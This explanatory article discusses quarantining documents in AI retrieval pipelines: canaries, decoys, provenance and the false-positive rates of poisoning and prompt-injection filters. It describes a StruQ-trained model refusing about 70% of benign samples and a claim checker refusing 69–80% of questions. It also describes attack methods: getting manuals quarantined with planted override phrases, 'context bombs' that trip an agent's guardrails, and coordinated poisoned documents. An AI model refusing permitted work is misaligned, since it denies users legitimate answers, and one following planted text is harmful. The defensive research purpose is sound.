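| Registered marker | Whether the text contains a string from the register | The Ontario engineering study, when a contractor sends back a copy |
| Licence restriction | Whether the owner's terms allow this use | A technical standard whose publisher forbids its use in AI systems |
| Leaked test material | Whether the text contains a test's questions, answers or canary | A correct answer key |
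| Suspected instructions | Whether any wording looks like a command to the model | A manual on how to ignore spaces when comparing two files |
| Missing provenance | Whether the document has a signature or a register entry | A new amendment to the building rules that nobody has registered yet |

A new contract with the publisher could release the technical standard the same afternoon, without anyone changing a word of it.

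Testers withhold leaked test answers because the answers are likely to be correct. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues studied AI agents that search the web while taking tests. For about 3% of the questions on three common tests, the agents found the questions and answers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. After the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on those questions fell. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) notes that answers also leak through forums, educational websites and question banks. A rule broad enough to catch those leaks would also hold back ordinary teaching material. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* gives the example of ornithologists discussing the answer to a test question about hummingbirds. A developer might well exclude their discussion from training data even though what they say may well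 be correct.

### Marked or unmarked, true or false

Staff can put a marker in an accurate document or a false one, and can leave either unmarked. The Ontario collection could contain all four kinds:

| | Accurate | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Marked** | The engineering study, with its random string | A decoy maintenance report on a pump the station doesn't have |
| **Unmarked** | The manufacturer's manual for a real pump | An inspection summary in which someone typed 80 degrees instead of 180 |

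A rule that quarantines marked documents would hold back the study and the decoy. The inspection summary would stay in the collection, where it could mislead an engineer. A poisoned document without a marker would also stay.

### Forty quarantined documents

Suppose a consulting firm has 1,000 documents. Staff put markers in 30 accurate client records, to trace any leak, and in 10 decoys about invented clients. A rule then quarantines every marked document.

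Ten of the 40 quarantined documents (25%) are false. That percentage reflects only which documents staff chose to mark. It would have been 10% if they had marked 90 accurate records and the same ten decoys, and 75% if they had marked ten accurate records and 30 decoys.

Now suppose that 40 of the 960 unmarked documents are also false because of ordinary mistakes, such as a mistyped fee.

| | Accurate | False | Share false |
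|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantined decoys | 0 | 10 | 100% |
| Quarantined client records | 30 | 0 | 0% |
| Unmarked documents | 920 | 40 | 4.2% |
| Whole collection | 950 | 50 | 5.0% |

Someone who knows these totals, and knows only that a particular document is in quarantine, can reasonably put the chance that it is false at 25%, five times the rate for the whole collection. This association exists because staff marked every decoy and very few genuine records. Among the genuine records the association is reversed, since none of the quarantined ones is false. Four fifths of the false documents are not in quarantine.

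The people who planted the decoys know that they are false because they made the clients up. They would know this even if the rule had never run, so the decoys are not an exception. If a register labels its decoys, a reviewer can separate the ten decoys from the 30 records without investigating any of them. Some planted falsehoods can be recognized without a register, such as ContextLeak's statement that the sun rises in the west.

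The planter's knowledge can go out of date, as it did with Agloe, so a register should record when someone last confirmed that an invented fact was false. That knowledge also covers only the invented parts. A decoy about a fictional client may still give the correct address of the firm's office.

### Making an accurate document look suspect

If a rule quarantines documents that contain a certain string, an outsider may be able to get an accurate document quarantined by adding that string. Suppose the pump manufacturer publishes its manual on a web page that allows comments, and someone posts a comment containing the BIG-bench canary or an order to ignore all earlier instructions. A pipeline that treats the page as one document may then quarantine the manual along with the comment, even though every setting in the manual is still correct.

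Kumar and Sahaym include getting benign documents blocked among an attacker's possible goals. An attacker can easily do this by adding a public canary string to a document. jmason.ie compares the BIG-bench canary to EICAR and GTUBE, two harmless strings that people use to test antivirus software and spam filters. Antivirus software reacts to a file containing the EICAR string even though the file has no virus. A company's private marker is harder to misuse because an outsider first has to see it. In either case, a reviewer can remove the added text and recheck the rest.

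Text can also stop a model directly. Tracebit, which sells decoy credentials and files, describes its tests of "context bombs" in *Context Bombs* (2026). These are short strings hidden in decoys and meant to trigger an AI attacker's own safety guardrails. They can work because a language model receives data and instructions as one stream of text. Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* cites a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that models don't inherently distinguish between the two.

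Tracebit gave AI agents limited access to an imitation company account on Amazon's cloud, with about 300 resources and ten possible routes of attack. In some runs, the account held one decoy secret containing a context bomb. Across 152 runs with five models, agents gained full administrator access in 57% of runs without the bomb and 5% of runs with it. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 93% to zero.

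The strings were unrelated to any fact about the account. The ones that stopped Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned dangerous biological topics, while the ones that worked best on Chinese models from Chinese providers mentioned politically sensitive topics. The weaknesses the agents had been exploiting were still there, and the real credentials still worked.

The accounts without a bomb had no decoy, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the string from the effect of the decoy. Including accounts with a decoy that held ordinary text would have separated them, though a decoy alone seems unlikely to explain a fall from 93% to zero.

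Tracebit acknowledges that a context bomb might also stop a company's own AI tools. If a retrieval pipeline indexed one by mistake, the model might refuse a harmless question even though every other passage in the prompt was accurate.

### Provenance and truth

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for Content Credentials, which are signed records of a file's history. Software can check that a record is well formed, that nobody has tampered with it and that its signer is on a list of trusted signers. In its answers to common questions, C2PA (2025) states that the credentials aren't a judgment on whether the provenance data is "true". C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, likewise says they aren't a judgment on whether the data is "good" or "bad".

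The disclaimer covers even the file's history. Suppose a signed record gives 3 March as the date an inspector created a report. A valid signature shows who vouched for that date. It doesn't show that the date is correct, let alone the temperatures in the report.

Missing provenance doesn't show that a document is false either. C2PA notes that people can change a file without updating its provenance record, so a rule that requires complete provenance could quarantine an accurate photograph because someone cropped it in old software.

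C2PA presents its credentials as a complement to fact-checking. EBU (2025), a report from the European Broadcasting Union, likewise treats verifying content and guaranteeing its origin as approaches that work best together. A company that checks only origin will let in a trusted publisher's mistakes. RAND's *Data Provenance* describes filters that score documents by signals such as citation counts and the author's institution. These signals may be a reasonable way to decide what to read first, but a much-cited paper can still contain a wrong number.

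### What would show that a claim is false

A document usually contains many claims, so a checker has to separate them first. Suppose an inspection summary states that a relief valve opened at 80 degrees on 3 March, as the standard requires. That sentence makes separate claims about the temperature, the date and the requirement. The maintenance log might confirm the date and contradict the temperature, while the checker would have to look up the requirement in the standard. Calling the whole summary false would then discard a correct date.

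The next step is to compare each claim with independent sources. Anyone who checked Rural's directory against Feist's would have found all four invented subscribers in both, because Feist had copied them. Suppose two engineers each record a wrong temperature 5% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong once in 400 cases. If the second engineer copies the first, both will be wrong once in 20 cases, and their agreement adds no evidence that the temperature is right.

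According to *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defenses, automatic filters that check for consistency assume that poisoned documents disagree with the other evidence. If an attacker plants five documents that support one another and the pipeline retrieves only one honest document on the subject, the honest one will look inconsistent.

Checkers also have to establish which date a claim applies to. He's thesis deals with UK building guidance, where several official editions of the same provision can coexist. A stair width may be correct for a building approved under an older edition but wrong for one designed today. In two of the test questions, the chatbot had to identify the official document a value belonged to, and it never named the governing one. He recommends that answers state the document, its edition and the date it took effect. Checkers should get that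 date from the issuing body, since an attacker can fake the date in a file's metadata.

A checker then needs at least three possible verdicts: supported, contradicted and not established. In He's system, a program compared each sentence of an answer with the evidence cited for it. In the main experiment, the program never found a contradiction, only sentences it couldn't confirm, so it didn't show that any of the attacker's claims was false. The system withheld or replaced answers containing those sentences, and every version that included the program refused 69% to 80% of the questions the attacker had targeted. This kept the attacker's answers from users, but it also cut accuracy on an unpoisoned collection by up to 74 percentage points.

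The reason for quarantining a document and the verdict on its accuracy belong in separate fields. For the inspection summary, one field might read "held 4 December, no signature" and the other "temperature contradicted by maintenance log, checked 6 December". If the inspector signs the summary on 7 December, staff can clear the hold for the missing signature, but the temperature is still wrong. With a single field marked "rejected", a colleague who reads the record a year later can't tell whether the document contained an error or only lacked a signature.

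### Accurate documents that filters remove

Researchers nearly always measure wrongful removals by counting the benign documents (those no attacker planted) that a filter removes. They don't check whether each document is accurate. But the benign documents in these tests include encyclopedia articles, medical abstracts and company reports, so a filter that removes many of them will remove a lot of accurate information.

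Kumar and Sahaym ran several published filters on four collections they had poisoned with PoisonedRAG-style texts. The table shows the share of benign documents each filter removed from the search results.

| Filter | General | Medical | Financial | Legal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction filter | 45.8% | 18.5% | 53.2% | 50.7% | 42.0% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 14.9% | 1.4% | 66.5% | 14.7% | 24.4% |
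| DRS | 15.4% | 3.5% | 9.4% | 12.8% | 10.3% |
| Cheng and colleagues' filter | 6.5% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 10.8% | 9.8% |
| RAGDefender | 2.5% | 5.5% | 11.9% | 2.9% | 5.7% |

The contradiction filter keeps the largest group of documents that don't contradict each other. On the medical collection, it removed 18.5% of the benign documents and none of the planted ones. On the general collection, it removed 45.8% of the benign documents and 6.5% of the planted ones, so a removed document was less likely to be poisoned than one it kept. This is probably because the planted texts agreed with one another and so formed the largest group.

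Kumar and Sahaym's figures can differ sharply from those reported by a filter's designers. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025), the paper on RAGDefender, reports no false positives in its error analysis. When Kumar and Sahaym ran the released RAGDefender program on PoisonedRAG's texts, it removed 5.2% of benign documents in one setting and 23.8% in another, though the second figure is uncertain (interval 5.9% to 42.9%).

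Even a low false-positive rate can flag many benign documents. *CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that searches a whole collection for groups of unusually similar documents. On about 2.68 million Wikipedia texts, it flagged 1.8% of the benign ones, or roughly 48,000. It also caught about 450 of the 500 texts the attacker had planted, so about 99% of the documents it removed were benign.

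Removing them did little harm there, because other documents contained the same information. The share of relevant documents that the search component found stayed at 48.4%. PromptGuard, which detects planted instructions, flagged many more benign documents, 27.9% on average across six collections and 57.5% in one of them. On questions that Jin and colleagues wrote from documents wrongly flagged by the filters they tested, PromptGuard and TrustRAG each lowered the answer score by about 10%. Losing a company's only record of a client's instructions would matter more than losing one of several articles on the same subject.

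*CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng et al., 2026) shows how far accuracy can fall when a model depends entirely on the retrieved documents. With no attack under way, TrustRAG removed 91.48% of the documents retrieved from the NeoQA collection, and accuracy fell from 29.13% to 5.79%. NeoQA's contents are fictional so that the model can't answer from memory. Most of the removed documents were therefore untrue of the real world, but TrustRAG could not detect that. It removes documents that cluster too tightly or conflict with what the model learned in training, and an accurate report of a later event could conflict in the same way.

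Filters for suspected instructions have a different weakness. They react to a document's wording or format, so they can flag harmless text. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen detectors on harmless text that software tools return to AI agents. One of them, PIGuard, gave the message "Password updated." the maximum suspicion score of 1.00. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages, but 30.1% of the harmless tool outputs in one test and 66.9% in a second, so a company that tried it only on web pages would not have seen the problem.

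Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, found that a detector with a nearly perfect score on standard test data blocked about a third of their benign texts on security subjects. They had chosen those texts to be difficult, so the figure doesn't estimate the error rate in ordinary use. The result is more worrying for a company whose files are mostly about security. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports that a model trained with a defense called StruQ refused about 70% of a small set of benign samples containing words such as "ignore" or "override". One sample was an instruction to override a default timeout by setting it to 300.

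Some detectors do much better. In Liu's tests, Horizon-Labs flagged at most 0.7% of the harmless tool outputs. With its threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, it caught 82% of the planted instructions in one test and all of them in the other.

### The case for quarantining first

Checking every claim in a ten-page study could take days, while a pipeline can serve a hostile document within seconds of indexing it. It is therefore often sensible to quarantine a document before anyone knows whether anything is wrong with it. Kumar and Sahaym use a standard rule for this decision. Let p be the probability that a document is hostile, and let ρ be the cost of admitting a hostile document divided by the cost of holding back a benign one. Holding the document has the lower expected cost when

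p ≥ 1 / (1 + ρ)

If admitting a hostile document would do 20 times as much harm as wrongly holding a benign one, staff should hold any document with at least a 4.8% chance of being hostile. Holding a document right at that threshold is the right decision even though it has a 95% chance of being benign. A company that follows this rule should expect many of its quarantined documents to be harmless.

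The calculation also gives a reason to review documents quickly. If holding a benign document for ten days costs the company ten times as much as holding it for one, ρ falls from 20 to 2 and the threshold rises to 33%, so many documents worth holding for a day are not worth holding for ten.

A long quarantine can also make answers wrong when nobody has planted anything. If a pipeline holds back an amendment to the building rules but keeps the edition it replaces, an architect who asks about stair widths may get the old figure with a correct citation. When He's filter held back a genuine amendment, accuracy did not measurably fall, but only because the amendment's wording still reached the model through the graph, as the planted claims had, in 14 of 16 measurable cases. A filter that closed that route would stop more planted claims but also leave the architect with the old rule. Staff can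 reduce the harm by reviewing official amendments first and having the chatbot display a notice when a document on the subject is awaiting review.
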